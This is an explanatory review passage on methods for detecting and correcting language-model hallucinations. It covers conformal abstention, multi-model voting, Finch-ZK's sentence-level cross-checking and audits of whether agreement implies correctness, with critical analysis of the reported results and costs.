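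| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 5.7% | 29.9% | 99 |

Abstaining withholds many correct answers. Without it, Llama 3.1 8B gets about 88 of every 100 questions right and 12 wrong. With the threshold, it gives about 69 right answers and 3 wrong ones and declines the other 28, so it withholds more than two correct answers for every wrong one. The threshold is still much better than declining 28 questions at random, which would leave about 8 wrong answers. With a 10% target, the same model answers 94% of the questions.

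The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory. The proof requires a stricter bound when the method tries many thresholds, because one may pass by luck, but the experiments did not use it. On a set of common-sense questions, Vicuna 13B had a valid threshold for the 5% target in only 14 of the 100 splits, and its average error rate in those was 5.5%.

### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods use labelled examples to limit future errors without assuming anything about the shape of the data. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use one to decide when a model should abstain. Given *n* labelled questions and a target error rate *α*, their rule picks the threshold with the fewest abstentions that satisfies

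(wrong answers given + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

With a target of 10%, the system may answer at most nine of 99 labelled questions wrongly. The added 1 allows for the next answer being wrong. With fewer than 19 examples, no threshold can meet a 5% target, and in the experiments the rule abstained on every question when it had only 10 or 15 examples.

This margin is much smaller than Dong and Shinnou's, but the guarantee is weaker in two ways. It holds on average over possible sets of labelled questions, so an unlucky set can lead to more errors than the target allows. It also limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including any the system declines. A system that answers 20 questions out of 100 and gets 10 of them wrong would meet a 10% target, although half its answers are wrong. *Pause and Reflect* (2026), which sets a threshold on the majority's share of the votes in a similar way,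 notes that a system that always abstains also satisfies the guarantee.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested their rule with Google's Gemini Pro. Their text-only score replaced entropy with a count of how many of ten extra samples the model itself rated as matching the main answer. The score worked well on questions about when a person could have visited a place, which the model often answered at length. With a 5% target and 3,200 labelled examples, the system declined 41% of these questions, compared with 61% when it used the probability of the answer's tokens.

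On trivia questions with a 10% target for wrong answers, the system using the text-only score declined every question when it had 300 or more labelled examples. This was probably because wrong answers on which all ten samples matched still made up more than 10% of all questions, and the threshold could not go any higher. A score based on token probabilities met the target while declining about 54% of questions.

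These guarantees assume that the labelled and future questions are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. A threshold set on trivia has no guarantee for medical questions. The model also has to stay the same, so if the provider updates it, the threshold must be set again using new samples. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) presents a more recent method for limiting errors among the answers given. It still relies on exchangeability, and its guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it becomes exact only as the number of labelled examples grows.

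The labels can also be wrong, and a guarantee of 5% errors is unreliable if they are wrong far more often than that. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked automatic marking by hand on 100 of the questions with long answers. A common measure of word overlap mislabelled 45 answers, while the language model mislabelled four when asked to compare each answer with the reference.

### Voting and entropy across several models

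A better threshold does not help when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) propose drawing the samples from several models instead, because they expect models with different training data and designs to be less likely to make the same mistake. Their method divides a fixed number of samples equally among the models and groups all the answers by meaning. Consortium voting is majority voting over these answers. Consortium entropy is the discrete semantic entropy of the groups, and the system can abstain when this entropy is too high.

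Suppose one model gives the wrong answer B in all ten of its samples. Alone, it would return B with an entropy of 0. Three other models each give the right answer A eight times and another wrong answer, C, twice. Together, the four models give 24 votes to A, 10 to B and 6 to C, so the system returns A with an entropy of 0.94. Combining the votes corrects the mistake, but the high entropy might lead the system to withhold the right answer.

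Till and colleagues used 15 models, mostly open ones from 2023 and 2024, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. Published sizes ranged from 6 billion to 141 billion parameters. The 11 tasks covered school mathematics, graduate-level science, eight academic subjects and common misconceptions. The researchers usually gave each team 40 samples per question and compared it with each member using all 40 alone. The table compares the teams with their best member on each measure.

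| Teams | Number of teams | Higher accuracy | Higher AUROC | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong models of similar ability | 586 | 92% | 92% | +1.8% |
| Strong models | 1,580 | 95% | 81% | +1.2% |
| Models of similar ability | 928 | 90% | 68% | +0.9% |
| Random teams | 1,000 | 66% | 8% | −4.0% |

The strong, well-matched teams usually won, but by small margins. Their accuracy was on average 1.3% higher than their best member's, which would raise a score of 80 to about 81. Compared with their median member, the gains were 3.7% in accuracy and 5.6% in AUROC. The median member is the fairer comparison for a developer who doesn't know in advance which model will do best. The 586 teams are far from independent tests, since they all draw on the same 15 models.

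Random teams of models had more trouble detecting errors than avoiding them. Weaker models often disagree with a right answer, which raises the entropy on questions the team gets right. Strong models gain more from a team, perhaps because their wrong guesses are less random, so a strong model answering alone is more likely to repeat them. Choosing a good team therefore requires some knowledge of the models' abilities. Till and colleagues estimated these with 1,000 questions from ten other subjects, but a developer could often use published benchmark scores instead.

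The teams often cost less than taking the same number of samples from their strongest member alone, because some of their samples came from cheaper models. Suppose one model costs 1 cent per answer and another costs 0.2 cents. Forty samples from the first cost 40 cents, while 20 from each cost 24 cents. Both options are still much more expensive than a single answer from the first model, which costs 1 cent.

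The tasks had answers that a program could easily compare, such as an option letter or a number. Free-text answers would also need an entailment check, which adds computation and errors of its own. Multiple-choice questions also have few wrong options, so models can agree on one by chance. Because every model gets the same number of votes, models that share an error can outvote the only one that gets an obscure fact right. Models from different providers do share some errors, and for those the combined entropy can be as misleadingly low as a single model's.

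## Finch-ZK: correcting an answer by checking it against other models

Consortium voting can choose between short answers, but it can't repair a paragraph that is mostly right. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) describes Finch-ZK, a system from Amazon Web Services that attempts such repairs. Finch-ZK compares each sentence of a long answer with answers from several models, rewrites the sentences that conflict with them, and then has a model revise the whole text. "Zero-knowledge" here means "zero-resource".

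### Sampling and scoring

By default, Finch-ZK collects ten comparison answers at temperature 1 from four models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. It presents the question in seven ways. Three are fixed: the original wording, the original with "Let's think step by step" added, and a request for at least 1,000 words. For the other four, a language model rewords the question, adds context before it, adds clarifying questions after it, or splits it into smaller questions. The system shuffles the models and the prompts once, then cycles through both lists together, so the ten samples cover ten of the 28 possible combinations and each model supplies two or three.

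A judge model, Claude 3 Haiku by default, compares each sentence of the original answer with each sample. It decides whether the sample supports the sentence, contradicts it, or contains too little on the subject to tell. Unlike SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant, Finch-ZK treats the omission of a detail as a separate, neutral result. Support counts as 0, contradiction as 1 and a neutral result as 0.5, with weights of 2, 4 and 1. If *a* samples support a sentence, *c* contradict it and *n* are neutral, its score is

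*S* = (4*c* + 0.5*n*) / (2*a* + 4*c* + *n*)

Suppose five samples support a sentence, three contradict it and two don't address it. The score is 13/24, or 0.54. Finch-ZK labels a sentence accurate if it scores at most 0.33, contradicted if it scores at least 0.67, and neutral in between. It sends contradicted and neutral sentences for correction.

With these weights, the system readily sends sentences for correction. If eight samples support a sentence and two contradict it, the score is 0.333, just above the cut-off for correction. The system also sends a sentence for correction if none of the samples mentions it, because ten neutral results give a score of 0.5. A true but obscure detail needs support from at least three of the ten samples to avoid correction, even if no sample contradicts it.

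The system requires stronger evidence to label a whole answer non-factual: at least one sentence must score 0.67 or more. When every sample either supports or contradicts a sentence, at least six of ten samples must contradict it to reach that score.

### Correcting a biography

Goel and colleagues illustrate the method with a short biography of Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist known for his work on distributed systems. The original answer had 11 sentences. According to the third, Lamport received his doctorate in mathematics from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1972. The year is right, but the university was Brandeis.

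Finch-ZK flagged only this sentence. The judge model summarised the conflict between the sentence and the samples, and identified Brandeis as the right university. An "improver" model, by default the one that wrote the original answer, then received the sentence, the summary and the judge's explanations. It replaced Berkeley with Brandeis and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. The correction was possible only because other answers contained the right university.

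In the last step, the improver receives the question, the corrected text and the samples, and writes a new version. This step changed nearly all of the Lamport passage, although Goel and colleagues present Finch-ZK as an alternative to wholesale rewriting. The new version adds Lamport's exact date of birth, the typesetting system LaTeX, the specification language TLA+ and several awards.

Finch-ZK then checked the new version and labelled all 12 sentences accurate. But one of them says Lamport is currently a principal researcher at Microsoft Research, and he had retired in January 2025, ten months before Goel and colleagues published the paper. The samples may well have agreed on his old job because most of the models' training text was written while he still had it. The first check also passed a sentence that lists the Massachusetts Institute of Technology among the places where he worked,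 apparently because he studied there. The final rewrite happened to remove it.

### Detection on FELM

Goel and colleagues tested detection on the data set from *FELM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which contains 847 ChatGPT answers on world knowledge, science and technology, writing and recommendations, mathematics, and reasoning. Expert annotators labelled each of the answers' 4,425 segments, most of them single sentences, as right or wrong. A third of the answers contained at least one error.

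The main measure is F1, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*):

*F1* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A checker that flagged every answer would have 100% recall but only 33.3% precision, for an F1 of 50%. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column gives the F1 for finding individual wrong sentences.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 for sentences |
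|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 33.3 | 100 | 50.0 | 30.1 |
| GPT-4 judge | 62.4 | 39.4 | 48.3 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4 judge, reasoning step by step | 64.7 | 46.1 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4 judge with retrieved text | 64.3 | 51.1 | 56.9 | 48.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 73.7 | 53.5 | 62.0 | 46.8 |
| Finch-ZK | 83.8 | 53.2 | 65.1 | 49.2 |

Going by the percentages, Finch-ZK and SelfCheckGPT each caught just over half of the answers that contained errors, about 150 of 282. Finch-ZK raised fewer false alarms, about 29 compared with about 54 for SelfCheckGPT.

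Finch-ZK was less precise with individual sentences. Only 45.8% of those it flagged were wrong, so a system that rewrote every flagged sentence would change more true sentences than false ones. These unnecessary changes could introduce errors.

Finch-ZK also scored higher than the GPT-4 judge with retrieved text, but this doesn't show that retrieval is worse in general, because the judges were different models. The GPT-4 results come from Chen and colleagues' original paper, which used a March 2023 version of GPT-4, while Finch-ZK used a later judge and samples from models released in 2025. When Goel and colleagues changed only Finch-ZK's judge, from Claude 3 Haiku to Llama 4 Scout, its F1 rose from 65.1 to 76.3. This 11.2-point gain is larger than the 8.2-point gap between Finch-ZK and GPT-4 with retrieval.

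The retrieval method also had no text to retrieve for 402 of the 847 answers, because FELM has no reference texts for mathematics and reasoning. For those answers, Chen and colleagues reused the unaided judge's scores. In the other domains, reference texts raised GPT-4's F1 from 49.6 to 61.3 on world knowledge and from 30.5 to 70.0 on writing and recommendations, but only from 36.4 to 38.2 on science and technology. These texts came from web pages that the annotators had already found, so a system that had to find its own evidence might do worse. A fair comparison would test the same judge with retrieved text and with samples from other models.

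### The contribution of the other models

In the comparison with SelfCheckGPT, the FELM answers came from ChatGPT, but SelfCheckGPT's ten samples came from Claude 4 Sonnet. Both methods therefore checked an older model's answers against newer models, and the experiment didn't measure how well ChatGPT's own samples would have exposed its errors.

When Goel and colleagues drew all of Finch-ZK's samples from Claude 4 Sonnet too, its F1 fell from 65.1 to 62.0, the same as SelfCheckGPT's. This suggests that the reworded prompts added little on this measure and that the gain of about three points came from using four models instead of one. That gain is uncertain, because F1 also varied by about two points, with no clear trend, when the number of samples changed. It was 64.6 with three samples, 66.7 with five, 65.1 with ten and 64.5 with 20.

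How the judge received its task made more difference. In batch mode, the judge compares all the sentences with a sample in one call, rather than making a separate call for each sentence. With the same judge, batch mode raised recall from 53.2% to 73.8% and F1 to 71.7, although precision fell to 69.8%. Asking the judge for one verdict on the whole answer lowered recall to 31.6% and F1 to 46.5, which is below the F1 from flagging everything.

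Earlier experiments give better evidence that a second model helps. SAC3, the question-rewording method, has a version that asks another model the original and reworded questions. Zhang and colleagues found that this raised AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88 on one set of general questions but did not improve it on another. They also saw cases in which a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one hallucinated.

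Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, tried to measure how much any method could learn from a model's own samples. They trained a neural network on labelled examples to predict errors from the pattern of agreement among the samples. The best existing method varied from test to test, though a simple average of the disagreement between samples did consistently well. In each test, the best method came close to the network's score, so a better formula for comparing the same samples would probably improve detection only slightly. Detection improved when the network was also given the level of agreement between the samples and those of a second model. On trivia questions, this worked for Llama 3 70B even when the second model was weaker.

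A much simpler calculation did almost as well as the network. If *D*₁ is the average disagreement among the model's own samples and *D*₂ is its average disagreement with the second model, the combined score is

*D* = (1 − *λ*)*D*₁ + *λD*₂

where *λ* sets the weight of the second model. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer ten times and the second model always disagrees. *D*₁ is then 0 and *D*₂ is 1, so with *λ* at 0.5 the score is 0.5 instead of 0. If the second model makes the same mistake, the score stays at 0.

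### Correcting answers on GPQA-diamond

Goel and colleagues tested correction on GPQA-diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. The baseline is a single answer from the model after it reasons step by step.

Few-shot chain-of-thought adds five worked examples to the prompt. Self-consistency chooses by vote among ten answers from one model, and cross-consistency does the same with ten answers from several models. Best-of-N generates ten answers and selects one. Goel and colleagues added a correction step to SelfCheckGPT for this test. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method chose the right option.

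| Method | Claude 4 Sonnet | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 71.7 | 68.2 |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | 68.2 | 67.7 |
| Self-consistency | 73.2 | 67.7 |
| Cross-consistency | 71.2 | 73.7 |
| Best-of-N | 73.7 | 67.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT with correction | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| Finch-ZK | 75.8 | 76.8 |

With Finch-ZK, Claude answered 150 questions correctly instead of 142, a gain of 4.1 percentage points. That was five more correct answers than with self-consistency and four more than with best-of-N. When all the samples came from Claude, Finch-ZK did not improve the answer choices, and accuracy stayed at 71.7%.

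Llama gained more, about 17 questions. However, SelfCheckGPT with correction, which sampled only from Claude 4 Sonnet, came within two questions of Finch-ZK. Much of Llama's improvement may therefore come from using one other strong model's answers, without the reworded prompts or the larger group of models.

Goel and colleagues report only the net change, so we don't know how many right answers Finch-ZK made wrong. This also makes it hard to judge whether Claude's gain could be luck. If Finch-ZK corrected eight wrong answers and spoiled none, a gain that large would be unlikely by chance. If it corrected 20 and spoiled 12, a net change of at least eight in either direction would occur by chance about one time in five.

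The results with different numbers of samples are another reason for caution. Claude's accuracy was 69.7% with three samples, four questions below the baseline, then 71.2% with five, 75.8% with ten and 78.8% with 20. Goel and colleagues state that using three samples and a batch judge maintains accuracy, but their results don't support this, because they report no accuracy for that combination and three samples with the ordinary judge gave lower accuracy than a single answer. The batch judge maintained accuracy with ten samples, at 75.8%.

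Newer models also make far fewer mistakes on this test. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a page of benchmark results, lists a top score of 95.45% as of 1 September 2026 and no longer adds new models because scores have levelled off. A model with that score gets about nine of the 198 questions wrong, so Finch-ZK would have to correct almost all of them to gain eight correct answers.

### Grading the full responses

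A response can reach the right option through faulty reasoning, so Goel and colleagues also had a language model grade each full response against the expert explanation that comes with the question. On this measure, Finch-ZK raised Claude's score from 50.0% to 59.1% and Llama's from 42.9% to 90.9%.

Llama's figure is hard to believe. The judge accepted 180 of its 198 responses, but only 152 of the 198 chose the right option, so at least 28 accepted responses had a wrong final answer. The judge seems lenient with Llama's responses but strict with Claude's, since it accepted fewer of Claude's than chose the right option.

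The leniency seems to depend on which model writes the final version. When Llama rewrote Claude's answers, the judge accepted 90.4% of them instead of 59.1%, while the share with the right option fell from 75.8% to 74.8%. Goel and colleagues suggest that a different model can correct biases that a model would leave in its own answers. But Llama's score rose just as much when it rewrote its own answers. Perhaps its rewrites contain fewer steps that the judge could mark as wrong, or repeat phrases that the judge associates with a correct explanation.

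A second set of grades, from Finch-ZK's own detection method, rose to 80.3% for Claude and 92.4% for Llama. These grades are even weaker evidence, because the last rewrite brings the text closer to what other models wrote, and the detector gives higher grades to text that agrees with other models' output.

Extended thinking, a setting that lets Claude reason at length before it answers, is a useful comparison because it needs no other models. Extended thinking alone barely changed the share of right options, at 72.2%, but the judge accepted 65.7% of the full responses, more than with Finch-ZK. Using both raised the share of right options to 80.3%, or 16 more questions than with extended thinking alone, but the share of accepted responses fell slightly to 64.7%. It is therefore unclear whether Finch-ZK improves an answer that the model has already thought through.

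### A comparison by human readers

Goel and colleagues also ran a small human study with 50 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. Claude 4 Sonnet answered each question, and Finch-ZK revised each answer using three samples and the batch judge. Three annotators with graduate-level education compared the original and revised answers without knowing which was which, and could look up facts. They preferred the revised answer for 42 of the 50 questions.

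The revised answers were also about 50% longer, averaging 229 tokens compared with 153. Readers may prefer a longer answer because it seems more complete, even if it is no more accurate. The annotators mentioned corrected errors among their reasons, but also praised the extra context, examples and coverage. In the eight cases where they chose the original, they usually thought a simple question didn't need the added detail.

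The study did not count false statements in either version. A longer answer makes more claims and so can contain more errors, even if a smaller share of its claims is false. Asking Claude for a longer answer without any checking would have shown how much of the preference was due to length.

### The cost of repeated sampling

Suppose one answer costs *a*, each comparison by a judge costs *j*, and the answer has *m* sentences. With *k* extra samples, the approximate cost of an answer and its check is

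*C* = *a* + *k*(*a* + *mj*)

Majority voting over short answers needs no judge, so it costs about as much as generating the answers. Checking text sentence by sentence costs much more. For the 11-sentence Lamport biography and ten samples, Finch-ZK's judge makes 110 comparisons, and each prompt contains the question, the whole answer and a whole sample. The judge is a cheap model, but repeating this text adds to the cost. Batch mode needs ten calls and cut the cost of detection from $0.3488 to $0.1709 per question.

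The table gives the costs that Goel and colleagues measured for Claude 4 Sonnet on GPQA-diamond. The costs for Finch-ZK and SelfCheckGPT cover both detection and correction. The fourth column shows how much more each method would cost than single answers for 100,000 questions.

| Method | Cost per question | Seconds | Extra cost for 100,000 questions | Right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | $0.0096 | 11.1 | – | 71.7% |
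| Extended thinking | $0.0165 | 36.6 | $690 | 72.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT, 10 samples | $0.3113 | 26.7 | $30,170 | 71.2% |
| Finch-ZK, 10 samples | $0.3877 | 37.9 | $37,810 | 75.8% |
| Finch-ZK, 10 samples, batch judge | $0.2361 | 48.7 | $22,650 | 75.8% |
| Finch-ZK, 3 samples | $0.1537 | 35.8 | $14,410 | 69.7% |
| Finch-ZK, 3 samples, batch judge | $0.1182 | 39.2 | $10,860 | not reported |

The standard version of Finch-ZK costs 40 times as much as a single answer. For 100,000 questions, the cost rises from $960 to $38,770. If the gain of eight questions in 198 is reliable and holds at that scale, the system would produce about 4,040 more right answers, at an extra cost of roughly $9.40 each, or about $5.60 each with the batch judge.

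A majority vote over ten Claude answers would cost about $0.096 per question. For 100,000 questions, that is about $8,640 more than single answers would cost. The vote got three more questions right than a single answer did, while Finch-ZK got eight more. Finch-ZK also revises the explanation, which a vote can't do because it only selects an answer option.

The delay grows from 11 seconds to 38, which is about as long as extended thinking takes. It grows much less than the cost because the system can run many calls at the same time. Batch mode saves money but adds about 11 seconds, probably because the judge has to write all its verdicts for a sample in one reply.

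A developer can also save money by checking fewer questions against a second model. Xue and colleagues propose a two-stage detector that first compares a model's own samples. It accepts the answer if they agree closely, flags it if they disagree widely, and samples a second model only for cases in between. However, a model that repeats the same wrong answer passes the first stage, so the detector never uses the second model on the errors where it would be most useful.

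Another option is to get more information from fewer calls. *BEACON* (2026) presents a detector that combines 31 measurements, including semantic entropy and how stable an answer is when the question changes. Its AUROC was 0.81, and a reduced version with four measurements and five calls still reached 0.78. On a set of yes/no questions, the AUROC was only 0.54, close to guessing. Both options only detect errors, so correcting an answer would take more computation.

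Finch-ZK also needs maintenance because it depends on several commercial models. Anthropic no longer offers three of the default models. According to its *Model deprecations* list, the company retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 19 February 2026, Claude 3 Haiku on 20 April and Claude 4 Sonnet on 15 June. Anyone who wants to use Finch-ZK now has to replace two of the four sampling models and the judge, then retest the cut-offs on labelled answers.

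## An audit of whether agreement means correctness

Comparing repeated samples works only if true answers recur and false ones vary. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) makes the same assumption about answers from several models. The assumption can fail because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, as Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*.

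How far a reader can trust agreed answers therefore depends on how many of them are wrong. If a model gives an agreed right answer to a share *r* of questions and an agreed wrong answer to a share *w*, the error rate among agreed answers is

*w* / (*r* + *w*)

If *r* is 60% and *w* is 5%, about 8% of the agreed answers are wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured such error rates on many samples.

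### Ding's experiment

The data came from 53 students in a graduate computer science course. Each student compared two setups on the same questions, either GPT-4.1 nano and the larger GPT-4.1 mini, mini with and without chain-of-thought (step-by-step reasoning), or mini and the full GPT-4.1. Each drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, and together they collected 265,000 samples on 394 different questions. The questions came from GPQA-diamond, the multiple-choice science test that Goel and colleagues used for Finch-ZK, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

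Ding compared the majority answer's share of the 50 samples with whether that answer was right, using a rank correlation. This is 0 if the two are unrelated and higher if questions with more agreement tend to be answered correctly. It was positive in all 12 combinations of setup and test, ranging from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. The correlations were probably lower on GPQA because wrong answers match by chance more often with its three wrong options than with AIME's 999.

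On both tests, the correlation was lowest for the full GPT-4.1. On the same GPQA questions, its average agreement was higher than mini's (89% compared with 82%), but its majority answer was right less often (48% compared with 52%). Post-training may have made its answers more uniform without making them more accurate, but Ding did not test this explanation.

### Accepting answers at 80% agreement

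Suppose a system accepts an answer when at least 80% of the samples agree on it and declines otherwise. The table applies this rule to Ding's GPQA results. Mini without chain-of-thought appears three times because each comparison involved different students.

| Setup | Wrong when answering everything | Questions accepted | Wrong per 1,000 accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 500 |
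| GPT-4.1 mini, compared with nano | 49% | 67% | 430 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, compared with chain-of-thought | 48% | 59% | 390 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with chain-of-thought | 42% | 59% | 280 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, compared with GPT-4.1 | 48% | 62% | 360 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 480 |

For GPT-4.1, the rule helps very little. Out of 1,000 questions, the system accepts 770 answers, about 370 of them wrong. It declines the other 230 questions, of which it would have got about 150 wrong and 80 right. The rule therefore catches fewer than a third of the errors and lowers the error rate only from 52% to 48%. With mini and chain-of-thought, it catches about 60% of the errors but also rejects about 155 right answers per 1,000 questions.

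A system in ordinary use would probably take far fewer than 50 samples, which makes 80% agreement easier to reach by chance. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, at least 80% of the samples will agree 37.5% of the time with five samples and 11% of the time with ten, but almost never with 50. Wang and colleagues call this a winner's curse, because the samples used to pick the winning answer overstate its share. They avoid it by choosing the answer with one set of samples and measuring its share with another.

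### Errors that a model repeats

Many of GPT-4.1's errors persisted across prompts written by different students. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who tested the model got a confident error, meaning at least 80% agreement with no more than 30% of the samples right. Often this was only two or three students. At least one student got a confident error on 50% of the questions.

Some of the agreement depended more on the order of the options than on their content. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions twice. GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer through all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, compared with 25% for an even spread. A developer could expose this false agreement by shuffling the options between samples, but this wouldn't work for open questions.

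*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on repeated errors separately from varying ones. An error counted as repeated if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. On trivia and science questions, semantic entropy separated varying errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across four open models. For repeated errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, and in six of the eight tests it was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

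A repeated error has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible, so a right answer can tie with it but can't score lower. Ties count as half, so the AUROC can fall below 0.5. If 80% of the right answers also have an entropy of 0, the AUROC is 0.4, because the detector ranks the right answer as more suspect than the wrong one in the other 20% of comparisons.

Tan and colleagues also compared models ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. Consistency checks may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve, even if the total number of errors falls.

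*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) gives a more dramatic figure for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. The agents were based on GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Llama. On the 36 hardest of 200 questions, there were 61 cases where an agent followed nearly the same steps on every run, and in 52 of those it was mostly wrong. But these questions counted as hard because the agents usually failed on them, so most consistent answers were bound to be wrong.

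### Errors that models share

In an exploratory check of whether another provider's models share these errors, Ding gave 48 of the GPQA questions to three Claude models, with ten samples each. The table covers 46 questions that the GPT-4.1 runs also included. Ding estimated chance by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserved the model's preference for certain letters.

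| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. The shared wrong answers also had high agreement within each model, so checking GPT-4.1 against a Claude model would have made some false answers look more reliable.

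Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the rate of false agreement is

*F* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, *F* is 0.5% when their errors are independent and 5% when the weaker model makes all of the better model's errors too. In tests of 15 open models, choosing models from different families lowered the average correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, which would reduce *F* in this example only from 2.9% to 2.2%. The measured reduction was similarly small, from 9.8% to 8.9%. That test read the models' judgements from their internal states instead of their text. With another way of reading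 those states, pairs from different families did slightly worse. The formula suggests that a more accurate second model may help more than an unrelated one.

Adding more models brings diminishing returns. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label the same 1,000 items and found an average correlation between their errors of 0.391. The number of independent votes that *k* models are worth is roughly

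*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

which gives 2.2 for the nine models. With 20 models and the same correlation it would be only 2.4. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. More accurate models also tend to make more similar mistakes, according to both *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025).

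Questions that every model gets wrong limit how accurate voting can be. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, so no method that picks one of their answers could score above 94.8%. The models also all missed the same 12.7% of GPQA questions asked without answer options. They did not necessarily give the same wrong answer, so disagreement could still signal an error.

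Other results are more encouraging for cross-model checks. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5 14B repeated were also repeated errors for Llama 3.1 70B. Their questions were open-ended, so the models were less likely to match by chance. Llama could also know the answer, whereas Ding's percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong.

Liu used agreement among four models to choose from 12 answers by Qwen3-235B. On olympiad mathematics, the chosen answer was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for a majority vote among Qwen's answers. All four models gave the same wrong answer on none of the AIME problems, 3% of GPQA questions and 14% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. The GPQA figure should be treated with caution, because the chosen answers were right only 35.9% of the time, about half Claude 4 Sonnet's rate alone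 in Goel and colleagues' experiment.

### Limits of the audit

Ding's accuracy figures are also puzzling. Claude Opus 4.7 got only 58% of the GPQA questions right, compared with 72% for the much older Claude 4 Sonnet in the Finch-ZK experiment. The questions were not exactly the same, but the gap suggests a problem with the prompts or the marking. Ding acknowledges that a minority of the questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled. Marking some right answers as wrong would inflate both the 48% error rate and the number of errors that models appear to share.

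The students' prompts varied, some students may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding later repeated the comparison between GPT-4.1 and mini on 48 questions, this time recording the versions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent and no more accurate, but the sample was too small to confirm that its agreement was a worse guide to correctness. The main audit also covers only one family of models, which has since been superseded, and includes no models trained specifically to reason before answering.

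Exam questions test reasoning more than recall, and agreement may be more useful for recall. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI asked models each factual question 100 times. Every model was more accurate on answers it gave more often, and o1-preview's accuracy roughly matched the frequency of its answers. In *Place Matters* (2025), Curran, Sporne and colleagues asked three commercial models from late 2024 to cite and summarise laws, taking ten samples each time. Hallucinations became rarer as the most common response became more frequent, with a rank correlation of −0.89. That correlation appears to be based on average rates at each level of agreement. Averaging removes most of the variation between questions, so the result isn't comparable with Ding's correlations.

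### Tests on newer models

Newer models make fewer errors, so fewer errors pass an agreement rule. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, mostly from professional exams. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it or reordering the options, and scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, asked models whether contracts supported statements about them. Each model judged each of 93 statements 12 times, with the request presented in four ways.

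| Questions and models | Rule for accepting | Wrong when answering everything | Accepted | Wrong per 1,000 accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Consistency of at least 0.8 | 8.7% | 89.7% | 58 |
| Contracts, Claude Sonnet 5 | All 12 answers agree | 15.3% | 81.7% | 79 |
| Contracts, GPT-5.6 Terra | All 12 answers agree | 20.0% | 77.4% | 111 |
| Contracts, Gemini 3.5 Flash | All 12 answers agree | 19.4% | 82.8% | 143 |

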